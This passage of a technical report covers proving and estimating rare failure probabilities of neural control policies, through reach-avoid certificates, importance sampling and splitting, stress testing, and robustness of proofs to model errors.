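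- **Linear system, harder layout.** The rule u = 2(s − 0.9·x₂), limited to between −1 and 1, works for every noise value. Here s = −2(x₁ − 0.9·x₂), limited to between −0.8 and 0.8, is the value at which the rule aims x₂. From the right, the state first drops below the unsafe box, moves left underneath it and then rises into the target, which takes about 15 steps.

The proofs are still an achievement, because the certificate has to meet its conditions even at states that a good policy never visits, and the verifier has to establish this for networks with tens of thousands of weights. But the threshold measures the strength of the proof more than the difficulty of the control problem. Badings and colleagues tried no threshold higher than 0.999999, so it doesn't mark the method's limit on these five tasks. A threshold of 0.999999999 would raise the level of the logarithmic certificate by only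 half, from 13.8 to 20.7, so they could perhaps have proved that too.

### What a harder test would need

A better test would include a task in which even the best policy sometimes fails, at a known rate close to the threshold. Suppose a robot has to pass a wall and hits it only if two consecutive noise values both exceed 0.96. With triangular noise, a value exceeds 1 − a with probability a²/2, which is 0.0008 for a = 0.04. Two such values in a row have a probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. If the robot faces this danger once per run and nothing else can go wrong, it narrowly meets the threshold of 0.999999.

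The verifier would probably fail on this task with the settings that Badings and colleagues used. They split the noise in each coordinate into 12 equally wide intervals, and the outermost interval has probability q = 1/72. The verifier uses the worst value in each noise cell, so it must treat this whole interval as dangerous. After one bad noise value, the certificate (before taking the logarithm) must be at least q times its level in the unsafe set, because otherwise it would rise on average at the next step. By the same reasoning, its starting value must be at least q² times that level. Since the starting value is at most 1, the level is at most 1/q², and the highest threshold the certificate can prove is 1 − q².

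| Noise intervals per coordinate | Probability q of the outermost interval | Highest provable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/72 | 99.98% |
| 24 | 1/288 | 99.9988% |
| 50 | 1/1,250 | 99.99994% |

With 50 intervals per noise coordinate, the outermost interval matches the dangerous range exactly. Two coordinates would then require 2,500 cells instead of 144 or 576, unless the verifier used narrow cells only near the ends.

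The same argument limits what the existing proofs can cover. On the square floor, 24 equal intervals per coordinate would give the rarest noise cell, at a corner, a probability of 1/82,944, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If one step from an initial state could take the robot into the unsafe set, at least one cell would add at least a million times this probability, or about 12, to the certificate's average value after that step, which has to be below 1. At 99.9999%, the verifier can therefore accept only policies that cannot take the robot from any initial state into the unsafe set in one step.

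A task with a known success probability would also show how far the proven bound falls below it, as the exact formula did for the walker. The testers could raise the threshold towards the true probability and record where the proofs start to fail. They should repeat the test with the policy's weights fixed, since otherwise the loop may make the policy safer and so easier to verify. The noise could also be unbounded, which usually rules out a failure probability of zero, but the verifier would need a way to handle values outside its cells. Badings and colleagues list robustness to changes in the system and in the specification as future work.

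### Thresholds reached by later methods

Later work has handled systems with more dimensions, though under different conditions. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) studied continuous-time systems with unbounded random disturbances. Their certificate resembles a RASM, with a level β in the unsafe set, and proves a success probability of at least 1 − 1/β. Because time is continuous, the proof also covers behavior between the steps of a discrete model.

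Their first method divides the state space into cells, computes guaranteed bounds for each condition in every cell, and uses the total violation of these bounds as the training loss. A loss of exactly zero proves that the conditions hold in every cell, so the method needs no separate verifier. During training, it splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass comfortably.

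With a fixed controller, this method proved a threshold of 0.95 in up to five dimensions. It took about 11 minutes in three dimensions, 71 minutes in four and 32 hours in five, where it needed 342,000 cells. An earlier method by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina ran out of memory on the same three-dimensional task. When Kong and colleagues trained the controller together with the certificate, they proved the same threshold on two two-dimensional tasks and two three-dimensional tasks. One of these tasks, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, took almost 23 hours.

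The threshold was set at 0.95 in advance, so the results don't show the highest threshold the method can verify. But 0.95 requires the certificate to rise only by a factor of 20, compared with a million for 0.999999. The method trains the certificate rather than its logarithm, so at higher thresholds it would probably run into the difficulty that stopped the baseline of Badings and colleagues.

| Method | Dimensions | Threshold | Kind of guarantee |
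|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | 2 and 3 | 0.999999 on five tasks | Proof, discrete time |
| Badings and colleagues | 3 and 4 | 0.9999 on two tasks, with timeouts | Proof, discrete time |
| Kong and colleagues, cells | 2 to 5 | 0.95 | Proof, continuous time |
| Kong and colleagues, samples | 10 | 0.999994 | Statistical, continuous time |

The guarantee in the last row is much weaker, although the reported probability is close to 99.9999% and the system has far more dimensions. Kong and colleagues trained a certificate in the ordinary way, then checked its conditions at a million randomly chosen states while adjusting the network's last layer to make β as large as possible. This took about a minute and a half. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, a random state violates the conditions with probability at most 0.00013. Kong and colleagues point out that the figure of 0.999994 is valid only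 if the conditions hold at every state.

A set of that size could affect every run. If the samples are spread evenly over a box, the exceptional set could be a slab that spans the box and takes up 0.013% of its width. If the slab lies between the start and the target, every successful run in continuous time has to cross it. The certificate might rise on every crossing, and the sampled states would probably not reveal it. More samples would make the slab thinner, but runs would still have to cross it.

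Mazouz and colleagues chose polynomial certificates partly because, they argue, a single neural certificate for all times needs a large network, while verification can handle only simple ones. Their certificate R is related to a RASM V by R = 1 − (1−ρ)·V. At a threshold ρ of 0.999999, changing V by 1 therefore changes R by only a millionth, whereas the logarithm of V goes from 0 to 13.8 as V goes from 1 to a million.

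## Estimating very small failure probabilities by simulation

A certificate gives only an upper bound on the failure probability. To estimate how often a policy actually fails, a tester has to simulate it, which takes a long time if it fails only once in a million runs. Importance sampling and importance splitting need far fewer runs, but both can miss an entire failure mode, and the tester can rarely tell from the results that this has happened.

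### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation estimates the failure probability p by the fraction of n runs that fail. The standard deviation of this fraction, divided by p, is the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(n·p)).

Estimating p to within a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, enough to see about 100 failures. For p = 0.000001, that is 100 million runs. The zero-failure rule requires only 3 million because it puts an upper limit on p instead of estimating it.

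For the square floor, a graphics card could complete 100 million runs in about a minute, but a driving simulator that takes one second per run would need more than three years for the same number.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a distribution Q in which failures are common, instead of the real distribution P. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose Q and simulate n runs from it.
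2. Give each failing run the weight P(run)/Q(run), which is how probable the run really is compared with how probable it was in the simulation.
3. Add up the weights of the failing runs and divide by n.

The estimate is correct on average because a run that Q makes a thousand times more frequent counts a thousandth as much. But Q must give some probability to every failing run that can really occur.

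The walker from the earlier example moves down with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1, and its exact failure probability is 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. If the simulator swaps the two probabilities, the walker usually moves up. Each step up then multiplies the run's weight by 1/9, and each step down multiplies it by 9. A failing run goes from 1 to 8, so it has seven more steps up than down, and its weight is always 9⁻⁷, or about 2.09 × 10⁻⁷.

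About 89% of the simulated runs fail, and 0.889 × 2.09 × 10⁻⁷ gives the exact failure probability. The only error comes from estimating the fraction of runs that fail, so a thousand runs give a relative error of 1.1%. Plain simulation would need about 43 billion runs to match this.

Making failures even more frequent can worsen the estimate. If the simulated walker moves up with probability 0.99, 99% of runs fail, but the variance of the estimate is infinite. Each step down in a failing run multiplies that run's weight by about nine, and the simulator takes such steps too rarely to represent them properly.

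For a neural policy, the simulator draws the noise from Q instead of its real distribution. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) show in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the weight of a run is then a product over its steps, where each factor is the real probability density of the noise divided by its density under Q. The policy and the rules of motion cancel out, so the tester can treat the network as a black box.

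Long runs are difficult because small mismatches multiply. One system that Delecki and colleagues tested has six noise values per step and 200 steps, which makes 1,200 factors. If these were independent, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their product would also average 1 but have a standard deviation of about 390.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting divides the path to failure into levels and estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before, without changing the noise distribution. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the failure probability as the product of these conditional probabilities, each of which is much larger and therefore easy to estimate.

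For the walker, the natural levels are the positions 2 to 8. The simulator starts a thousand runs at 1 and counts how many reach 2 before 0. The true chance is 0.1, so about 100 do. It then starts a thousand new runs at 2 and counts how many reach 3 before 0. The chance of this is about 0.11, as it is for each of the remaining five levels. Multiplying all seven chances gives 1.86 × 10⁻⁷.

These 7,000 runs give a relative error of 24%, and reaching 10% takes about 40,000 runs. For the same 10% error, plain simulation needs 540 million runs and importance sampling with the swapped probabilities needs only 13. But importance sampling requires the tester to find a good noise distribution, while splitting needs only a score that measures how close a run is to failure and a simulator that can restart from a saved state.

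In a more realistic system, runs reach a level in many different states, so the simulator has to save those states. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes this for an automated-driving controller. The score measures how close a simulated drive comes to breaking a traffic rule. At each stage, the method discards the drives that didn't reach the next level and replaces them with copies of randomly chosen drives that did. It then simulates each copy again from the moment it crossed the level.

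The choice of levels strongly affects efficiency, as *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out. If the tester used only positions 4 and 8 as levels for the walker, the same 7,000 runs would give a relative error of about 145% instead of 24%. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) avoids choosing levels in advance by discarding a fixed fraction of the runs at each stage and using the remaining runs to set the next level. If the tester discards 90% each time, estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes six stages.

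Even a score that seems reasonable can cause the simulation to miss failures. Suppose a robot's runs are scored by distance to the nearest obstacle, and at one spot in the open the network outputs a wrong action that sends the robot straight into an obstacle. Runs that pass through this spot look safe until shortly before the collision, so the early stages may discard them.

### Samplers that learn

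For most systems, nobody knows in advance which noise leads to failure, so the cross-entropy method learns this from simulated runs. It starts with a milder definition of failure, fits a noise distribution to the runs that meet it, draws new runs from that distribution, and repeats this with stricter definitions until it reaches the real one. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when a system can fail in several distinct ways (failure modes).

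Delecki and colleagues trained a more flexible sampler. At each step, two small neural networks use the current state to set the mean and spread of the normal distribution from which the simulator draws the noise. Training also gives some weight to near misses, because real failures are too rare at first to learn from.

They compared this sampler with plain simulation and the cross-entropy method on four systems. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs. The reference value came from 10 million runs of plain simulation. The table shows the average relative error and its spread over the trials, in percent.

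| System | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 ± 88 | 63 ± 175 | 6 ± 10 |

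The new sampler was clearly better, but the reference values are uncertain. For the pendulum, 10 million runs produce only about 196 failures, which gives the reference value a relative error of 7%, so the sampler's average error of 4% can't be distinguished from zero. Most of the controllers were also hand-designed, and failures were at least 20 times as frequent as a 99.9999% threshold allows. The results therefore provide little evidence about neural policies at that threshold.

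### Missed failure modes

The main danger of these methods is that they can miss one of the ways a system fails, as the cross-entropy method did with the pendulum. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were therefore about half the true value, yet they looked reliable because they varied little between trials.

A simpler example shows why the error stays hidden. Suppose a robot crashes if a gust of wind is more than five standard deviations from the average in either direction, and gusts follow a normal distribution. The failure probability is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. A tester who considers only gusts from the left shifts the distribution to centre it on the left-hand limit. With 10,000 runs, the tester gets an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and calculates a relative error of only 2.4%. A strong gust from the right would have an enormous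 weight and correct the estimate, but it occurs about once in 10²³ simulated runs. If the tester instead draws half of the gusts from a distribution centred on each limit, the estimate is right and the relative error is still 2.4%.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this happens in general for examples of this kind. The true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, while the one the tester calculates remains moderate. They also tested the methods on a two-dimensional problem with two failure modes and probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one mode and gave estimates about 50% too low, with an apparent relative error mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method worked well with a mixture of two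 normal distributions, but a tester would have to know that two are enough.

The usual diagnostics only partly help:

- **Average weight.** The weights of all runs, including those that succeed, should average about 1. For the walker with swapped probabilities, one ninth of the runs succeed, each with a weight of 9, so they do. But missing a failure mode with a probability of one in a million lowers the expected average by only a millionth.
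- **Dominant weights.** If a few runs supply most of the total weight, the estimate is unreliable. In the gust example, no run stands out, because the simulator never produces the runs with enormous weights.
- **Repetition.** Repeating the whole procedure reveals a missed mode if the estimates disagree. On the pendulum, they agreed because the two modes are about equally likely. It would have been more useful to look at the failing runs and ask why the pendulum always fell the same way.

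A more cautious tester draws some of the runs, say 10%, from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so the variance stays finite. However, to have a 95% chance of seeing a missed mode with a probability of one in a million, the tester needs 3 million of these ordinary runs, as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

No sampler can avoid this limit for a system that is a complete black box. If all possible runs are divided into a million groups, each with a real probability of one in a million, at least one group will come up no more than once per million simulated runs on average, whatever distribution the sampler uses. That group could contain the failures. Any method guaranteed to do better must use some knowledge about the system.

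Arief and colleagues assume that if a disturbance causes a failure, so does every disturbance at least as extreme in all coordinates. Each safe run then shows that all milder disturbances are also safe. They train a neural network to separate safe from failing disturbances, then move its boundary until it labels as safe only what the observed runs have shown to be safe. The probability of a disturbance outside this safe region is an upper bound on the failure probability, and importance sampling can estimate it efficiently because the boundary is known. In their two-dimensional test, the bounds always enclosed the true value. A neural policy may violate the assumption, however, because it can cope with a strong gust and still react wrongly to a moderate one.

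### Guiding the sampler with a failure-probability function

Let h(x) be the failure probability from state x. If the simulator multiplies the probability of each possible next state x′ by h(x′)/h(x), every run fails and has a weight of exactly h(x₀), so one run is enough to find h(x₀). A tester who knew h would not need to simulate, but an approximation to h can still make a good sampler. For the walker, h(x) is almost proportional to 9^x. Using 9^x instead multiplies the probability of a step up by 9 and divides that of a step down by 9, which gives the swapped probabilities.

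A certificate can also guide the sampler, because it gives an upper bound on the failure probability from every state. The walker's certificate V(x) = 8^(x−1) leads to a sampler that moves up with probability 0.877. A thousand runs then give a relative error of 1.4%, nearly as good as the 1.1% from the swapped probabilities.

A valid certificate also removes the problem of hidden weights. With V as the guide, each step multiplies a run's weight by E[V(x′)]/V(x′), with the average taken over the real noise. The expected decrease condition makes this factor less than V(x)/V(x′), so the product of the factors up to the step where V reaches the unsafe level 1/(1−ρ) is at most V(x₀)·(1−ρ). The simulator can then return to the real noise, which leaves the weight unchanged. Since the certificate requires V(x₀) ≤ 1, no failing run can have a weight above one in a million at a threshold of 0.999999.

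This would let a tester combine proof and simulation. If 3,000 runs drawn this way from one initial state all succeed, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that at most one in a thousand such runs fails. Since each failure has a weight of at most one in a million, the real failure probability from that state is at most 10⁻⁹, with the same confidence. This conclusion depends on the certificate being valid. Unlike the original proof, it has a confidence level and covers only one initial state.

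In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used a learned failure-probability function for neural policies that have no certificate. They assumed that the tester can choose the starting conditions but not the noise during the run. The best sampler then picks each starting condition with probability proportional to its real probability times the square root of its failure probability.

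Suppose that 1% of starting positions fail once in a hundred runs and the rest fail once in a million. The square-root rule starts half the runs from the bad positions and needs about 39,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with 990,000 for plain simulation. Using the failure probability itself instead of its square root would start 99% of the runs from the bad positions. This would be no better than plain simulation, because the rare failures from ordinary positions would have large weights.

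The finished policy fails so rarely that the function is hard to learn from it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on data from earlier stages of training, when the policy failed more often. One task was to keep a simulated humanoid standing, where the finished policy typically fell once in 110,000 episodes. The other was to drive a simulated car around a track without hitting a wall. The table shows how many episodes it took to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of 3 at least 95% of the time.

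| Task | Plain simulation | Learned guide |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The guided sampler could miss a failure mode without a sharp rise in the variance that a tester sees. Uesato and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that these results show the sampler covers all failure modes because, they say, missing one would make the variance explode. They compared their estimates with up to 20 million plain episodes, which rules out large errors on these tasks, but a sampler that missed half of the failures would still give an estimate within a factor of 3 of the true probability. The approach also assumes that the finished policy fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain simulation alongside the guided sampler and using the plain estimate if that simulation finds several failures.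 This at most doubles the amount of simulation.

### A test of automated-driving software

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies importance sampling to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The researchers modelled ordinary traffic on recordings of human drivers, then made dangerous manoeuvres by the surrounding vehicles more frequent and reweighted the results. Some of them had earlier trained background vehicles for such tests in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023).

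The estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about a thousand times the rate of an average human driver. The test also showed that the software could stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault the developers then fixed.

At this crash rate, plain simulation would have reached a relative error of 10% after about 33,000 miles, compared with about 33 million miles for a system as safe as a human driver. The result is therefore useful evidence about Autoware but a weak test of how well the method handles very rare failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that the estimate is an average over traffic situations. It therefore doesn't bound the crash rate in each situation.

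### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) treats this search as a reinforcement learning problem, in which an algorithm learns to choose the most probable disturbances that lead to a failure. Lee applied it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely ways a near miss could occur. An extension looks for failures in one version of a system but not in another, which helps engineers check an update.

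The search doesn't estimate how often a system fails. The walker's most likely failing run, seven steps straight up, has a probability of 10⁻⁷. That is just over half of the walker's total failure probability, and in systems with many possible paths, a single path usually makes up a much smaller share. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search also tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to find crashes that no driver could have avoided. Building knowledge about driving into the search produced a wider range of failures. A tester could use the failures it finds as starting points for an importance sampler, which would reduce the risk of missing a mode but not eliminate it.

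### Extrapolating from observed tails

When a test produces no failures, a tester can fit a curve to the most dangerous results and extend it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful outputs of language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how likely each query was to produce such an output, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a logarithmic scale, and forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts for specific harmful outputs were within a factor of ten. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a distribution to all the values. They caution that ten values are few and that the test set may not reach the extreme tail. In a comparison on small language models, *Estimating the Probabilities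 of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that importance sampling had lower average errors than extrapolation. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and then estimates their probability as zero. For a robot, a tester could extrapolate from how close ordinary runs come to an obstacle. The forecast could be too high, because bounded noise may make a collision impossible, or too low, because the network may act differently at positions that no observed run has reached.

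## What happens to the bound when the system model is wrong

Certificates and simulations both rely on equations that this report has so far treated as exact. Badings and colleagues assume that the system's dynamics are known and that each noise value is drawn independently from a known distribution with a limited range. A real robot only approximately meets these assumptions. At a threshold of 99.9999%, departures from them must be either extremely rare or small enough that the certificate still holds.

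### Small errors in the noise distribution

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that at every step, whatever happened before, the real noise distribution is within total variation distance δ of the modelled one. The real and modelled noise can then be paired so that they differ with probability at most δ per step. The real and modelled robots move identically until the noise first differs, which happens within T steps with probability at most Tδ. The failure probability can therefore rise by at most Tδ.

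If a proof limits the failure probability to one in a million and runs last up to 100 steps, δ must be at most 10⁻⁸ to keep the real failure probability within two in a million. This allows one unmodelled event, such as a wheel slipping on a wet patch, per 100 million steps, or about one in three years of non-stop operation at one step per second.

For runs without a fixed length, T can be the average number of steps the modelled run takes. A certificate gives an upper limit on that average, such as the 11.4 steps for the walker.

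Such a small δ is hard to establish by measurement. Under the zero-failure rule, ruling out even one specific kind of unmodelled event at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per step with 95% confidence requires observing 300 million steps without that event. That equals 3 million runs of 100 steps, as many as it would take to test the policy directly. At this level, a proof saves testing only if engineers have other grounds for trusting the noise model, such as a physical limit on how hard the motor can push.

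Dependence between steps can raise the failure probability as much as a wrong distribution can. The earlier example of a robot that hits a wall only after two consecutive noise values above 0.96 had a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose the second value repeats the first in 1% of cases and is independent otherwise. Each value on its own still has the assumed distribution, but the failure probability rises to 0.0008 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0008), or 8.6 × 10⁻⁶. The robot now fails more than 13 times as often and no longer meets the threshold.

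### Cutting off the tails

Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which is unbounded. A verifier that needs a bounded range has to cut the distribution off, and the discarded probability counts towards δ. The table lists the discarded probabilities for one noise coordinate.

| Cut-off in standard deviations | Discarded per step | Discarded over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻³ |
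| 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Over 100 steps, cutting off the noise at five standard deviations adds 57 times the failure probability allowed in the proof. Cutting it off at six adds only a fifth of the allowed probability. The wider range takes little extra computation, because the verifier needs only some extra noise cells.

The bigger worry is that the real tails may not be normal. If the noise has three times its usual standard deviation in one step out of a thousand, the overall standard deviation rises by only 0.4%. A sample of a thousand steps would contain about one such step, and its noise would probably look ordinary. But the noise would exceed six of the usual standard deviations with probability 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per step, or about 0.45% over 100 steps. The proof doesn't cover these values, although not all of them would cause a failure.

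Claims with a time limit don't require truncating the tails of the noise distribution. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) describes certificates for unbounded noise. The method constrains the certificate's expected value at each step, then shifts and scales the certificate into a nonnegative supermartingale, which bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within T steps. The bound covers safety but not reaching a target, and it still depends on the assumed noise distribution being correct.

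### Slack in the certificate

The Tδ limit assumes that every departure from the model leads to failure. A certificate can often do much better, because it usually falls by more than it has to. Let V be a logRASM that falls by at least ε at every step, in the sense of the third condition:

ln E[exp(V(x′))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where x′ is the next state. Suppose that the real probability density of every noise value is at most e^η times the assumed density. The real average of exp(V(x′)) is then at most e^η times the assumed average, because exp(V) is never negative. Taking logarithms gives

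ln E_real[exp(V(x′))] ≤ V(x) − ε + η.

If ε is greater than η, the third condition still holds with the smaller decrease ε − η. The other two conditions don't involve the noise. V is therefore also a valid logRASM for the real system, and the one-in-a-million bound remains the same for runs of any length.

The walker's certificate, 8^(x−1), is multiplied by 0.9125 on average at each step, so its slack is −ln 0.9125, or about 0.092. The probability of a step up can therefore rise from 0.1 to almost 0.1096 without affecting the proven failure bound of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. The general limit gives a far weaker guarantee, since an error of 0.0095 per step over an average of up to 11.4 steps could add 0.11 to the failure probability.

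A verifier can prove a chosen amount of slack by subtracting η from the right side of its check in every cell. For a cell on the square floor where V falls by 1 at the centre and K is 265, the mesh size has to be below 1/265 without extra slack and below 0.9/265 with η = 0.1, which means about 23% more cells. The proof then holds for densities up to 10.5% above the assumed ones. This can correspond to a total variation distance as large as 0.095 per step, more than nine million times the 10⁻⁸ calculated above. Allowing densities up to twice the assumed ones would take over ten times as many cells, because the slack would use up most of the fall at that point.

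This protection fails for noise outside the assumed range, where the assumed density is zero and no multiple of it can bound the real density. It can also fail just inside the range. The benchmarks' triangular density drops to zero at its ends, so if the real range is 1% wider, the ratio of the real density to the assumed one has no upper limit near those ends.

Slack can also cover such an error if the real next state is always within a distance d of the modelled one under the same noise. V then differs between the two states by at most L_V·d, where L_V is the certificate's Lipschitz constant, so slack above L_V·d is enough. On the square floor, L_V averaged 65.4. Noise with a 1% wider range shifts each coordinate by at most 0.0005, which requires slack of 0.065. Motors that are 1% stronger than modelled shift each coordinate by up to 0.002, which requires slack of 0.26. This method does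 not cover rare large jumps, for which the Tδ limit applies.

Distributionally robust methods design the controller to tolerate errors in the assumed noise distribution. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) treats the environment as an opponent that can pick, at every step, any noise distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the assumed one. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee holds whichever distributions the opponent picks.

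For one-in-a-million claims, however, the permitted distance would have to be tiny. An opponent allowed a Wasserstein distance of r at each step can move probability mass r by a distance of 1. If a jump of that length can cause a failure, keeping the added risk over 100 steps within one in a million requires r to be at most 10⁻⁸.

### Sensors, delays and starting positions

The policy in the model receives the exact state, but a real robot estimates its position from sensors. A position error e changes the action by up to L_π·e, which changes the robot's movement and so changes V at the next state by up to L_V·L_f,u·L_π·e. With the average constants on the square floor, this bound is 65.4 × 0.2 × 5.25 × e, or about 69e, so a position error of 0.01 can require slack of 0.69. If a camera occasionally mistakes a reflection for the target, the error has no useful upper limit, so such mistakes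 have to be as rare as any other unmodelled event.

A delay of one step causes more trouble. If the robot acts on its previous position, that position can differ from the current one by 0.25 in each coordinate. By the same calculation, V could change by 34, but it rises by only 13.8 from the initial states to the unsafe set. The remedy is to include the action that has not yet taken effect in the model's state. But that makes a two-dimensional task four-dimensional, and at a mesh size of 0.01 the number of cells grows from 40,000 to 26 billion.

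A robot that starts outside the initial set loses only part of its guarantee. From any modelled state x, the failure probability is at most exp(V(x)) divided by a million. V is at most 0 in the initial set and can rise by at most 65.4 per unit of distance, which gives these worst cases:

| Distance from the initial set | Failure probability at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
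| 0.03 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 0.48 |

An operator who knows where the robot is can evaluate V at that position and may get a much better bound. Displacing the robot by a few hundredths of a unit weakens the guarantee only slightly, but displacing it by a tenth of the floor's width may leave almost no guarantee.

### What happens between time steps

A discrete-time proof misses any run that passes through an unsafe area between two steps, and the effect can be large when the noise acts continuously. For example, if a particle moves at random with no preferred direction, then once it touches a boundary, it is equally likely to end the interval on either side, so checking only its final position misses half of the crossings.

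Discrete equations can also misrepresent the motion. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) compares a system that moves continuously towards zero, at a speed of half its current distance per unit of time, with a discrete version that halves the distance at every step. After one unit of time without noise, the continuous system has 61% of its original distance left and the discrete one has 50%.

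Their certificates apply to the continuous equations directly. The expected change over one step is replaced by the expected rate of change at each instant. In one dimension, for a certificate V, a drift f and a noise strength g, this rate is

f(x)·V′(x) + ½·g(x)²·V″(x).

The expected rate of change of V must stay below a fixed negative number at every state outside the target where V is below its unsafe level, β. If V is at most α at the initial states and at least β in the unsafe set, the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − α/β, and this covers every moment of the run. The verifier needs bounds on the network's second derivative in each cell. These are much looser than bounds on V itself, so the verifier often has to split cells.

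Neustroev and colleagues proved reach-avoid claims at 0.9 on two tasks with two-dimensional states, one of them an inverted pendulum with a neural policy. A single check took 15 to 21 seconds on average. At 0.9, the certificate has to rise by a factor of only 10, so these results are little evidence of whether the method could reach 0.999999.

They also claim that the system stays in the target afterwards with probability 0.9. This is doubtful for the pendulum, because their setting assumes that the noise vanishes at the resting point. The noise in their pendulum has constant strength, which will eventually push it out of any limited target area. The reach-avoid bound doesn't depend on this claim.

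Continuous-time models introduce another mismatch with the real system, because the modeled policy reacts at every instant, while a digital controller holds each action until the next update.

### Reusing a proof after a change

Sometimes engineers know where the model is wrong but not how. Water on a warehouse floor, for example, changes the robot's motion only in the wet area. The VeRecycle method of Lutz and colleagues calculates how much of an existing guarantee survives any change confined to a known region. If C is an ordinary RASM and m is its lowest value in that region, the new threshold is

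min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

The bound counts every run that enters the region as a failure. By the same argument that limits entry into the unsafe set, this happens with probability at most 1/m, so the certificate gives no guarantee if m is below 1. Lutz and colleagues also proved that no higher threshold can follow from the same certificate without further knowledge of the change, because the robot might get stuck in the region forever.

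To keep a threshold of 0.999999, the certificate C must be at least a million throughout the changed region. If its lowest value there is a thousand, the threshold drops to 0.999. In one warehouse example, an obstacle makes a room off the robot's route unsafe, and the threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.70 because C is low in that room. Nothing in its training had required it to be high there.

Lutz and colleagues tested VeRecycle on a nine-room building, with unknown dynamics in one room at a time. For trips across the building, it retained an average success bound of 0.38, compared with 0.20 from searching for new certificates from scratch and 0.42 from retraining the old ones. VeRecycle needed about a thousandth as much computing time as a full new search, which took about 15 minutes per leg of the trip. These bounds are far below 0.999999. At that level, the method would be useful mainly if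 training also raised the certificate's value where changes are likely.

### Certificates for unknown parameters

In other cases, the form of the equations is known but the value of a parameter, such as the friction of the floor, is not. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add each unknown parameter to the state as an extra coordinate that never changes. A single certificate, which depends on both the original state and the parameters, then proves the specification for every parameter value in a given range.

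The algorithm searches for polynomial certificates for polynomial systems. In one example, a walker starts between 2 and 3 on a line and must reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. Each move is the sum of a chosen action of up to 0.6, an unknown drift, and noise between −0.75 and 0.25. The algorithm proved that the walker can meet this requirement for every drift between 0.25 and 0.5.

This case is easy because, with the action at 0.6, the walker moves up by at least 0.1 at every step, whatever the noise, so it always succeeds. But the certificate the tool found falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, which leaves almost no slack for errors that the parameters don't cover.

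In the search for all workable parameters, the tool classified 87.5% of the parameter range in 83 seconds for one variant of the example. For another variant, it did not reach that percentage within 15 minutes with either of two solvers.

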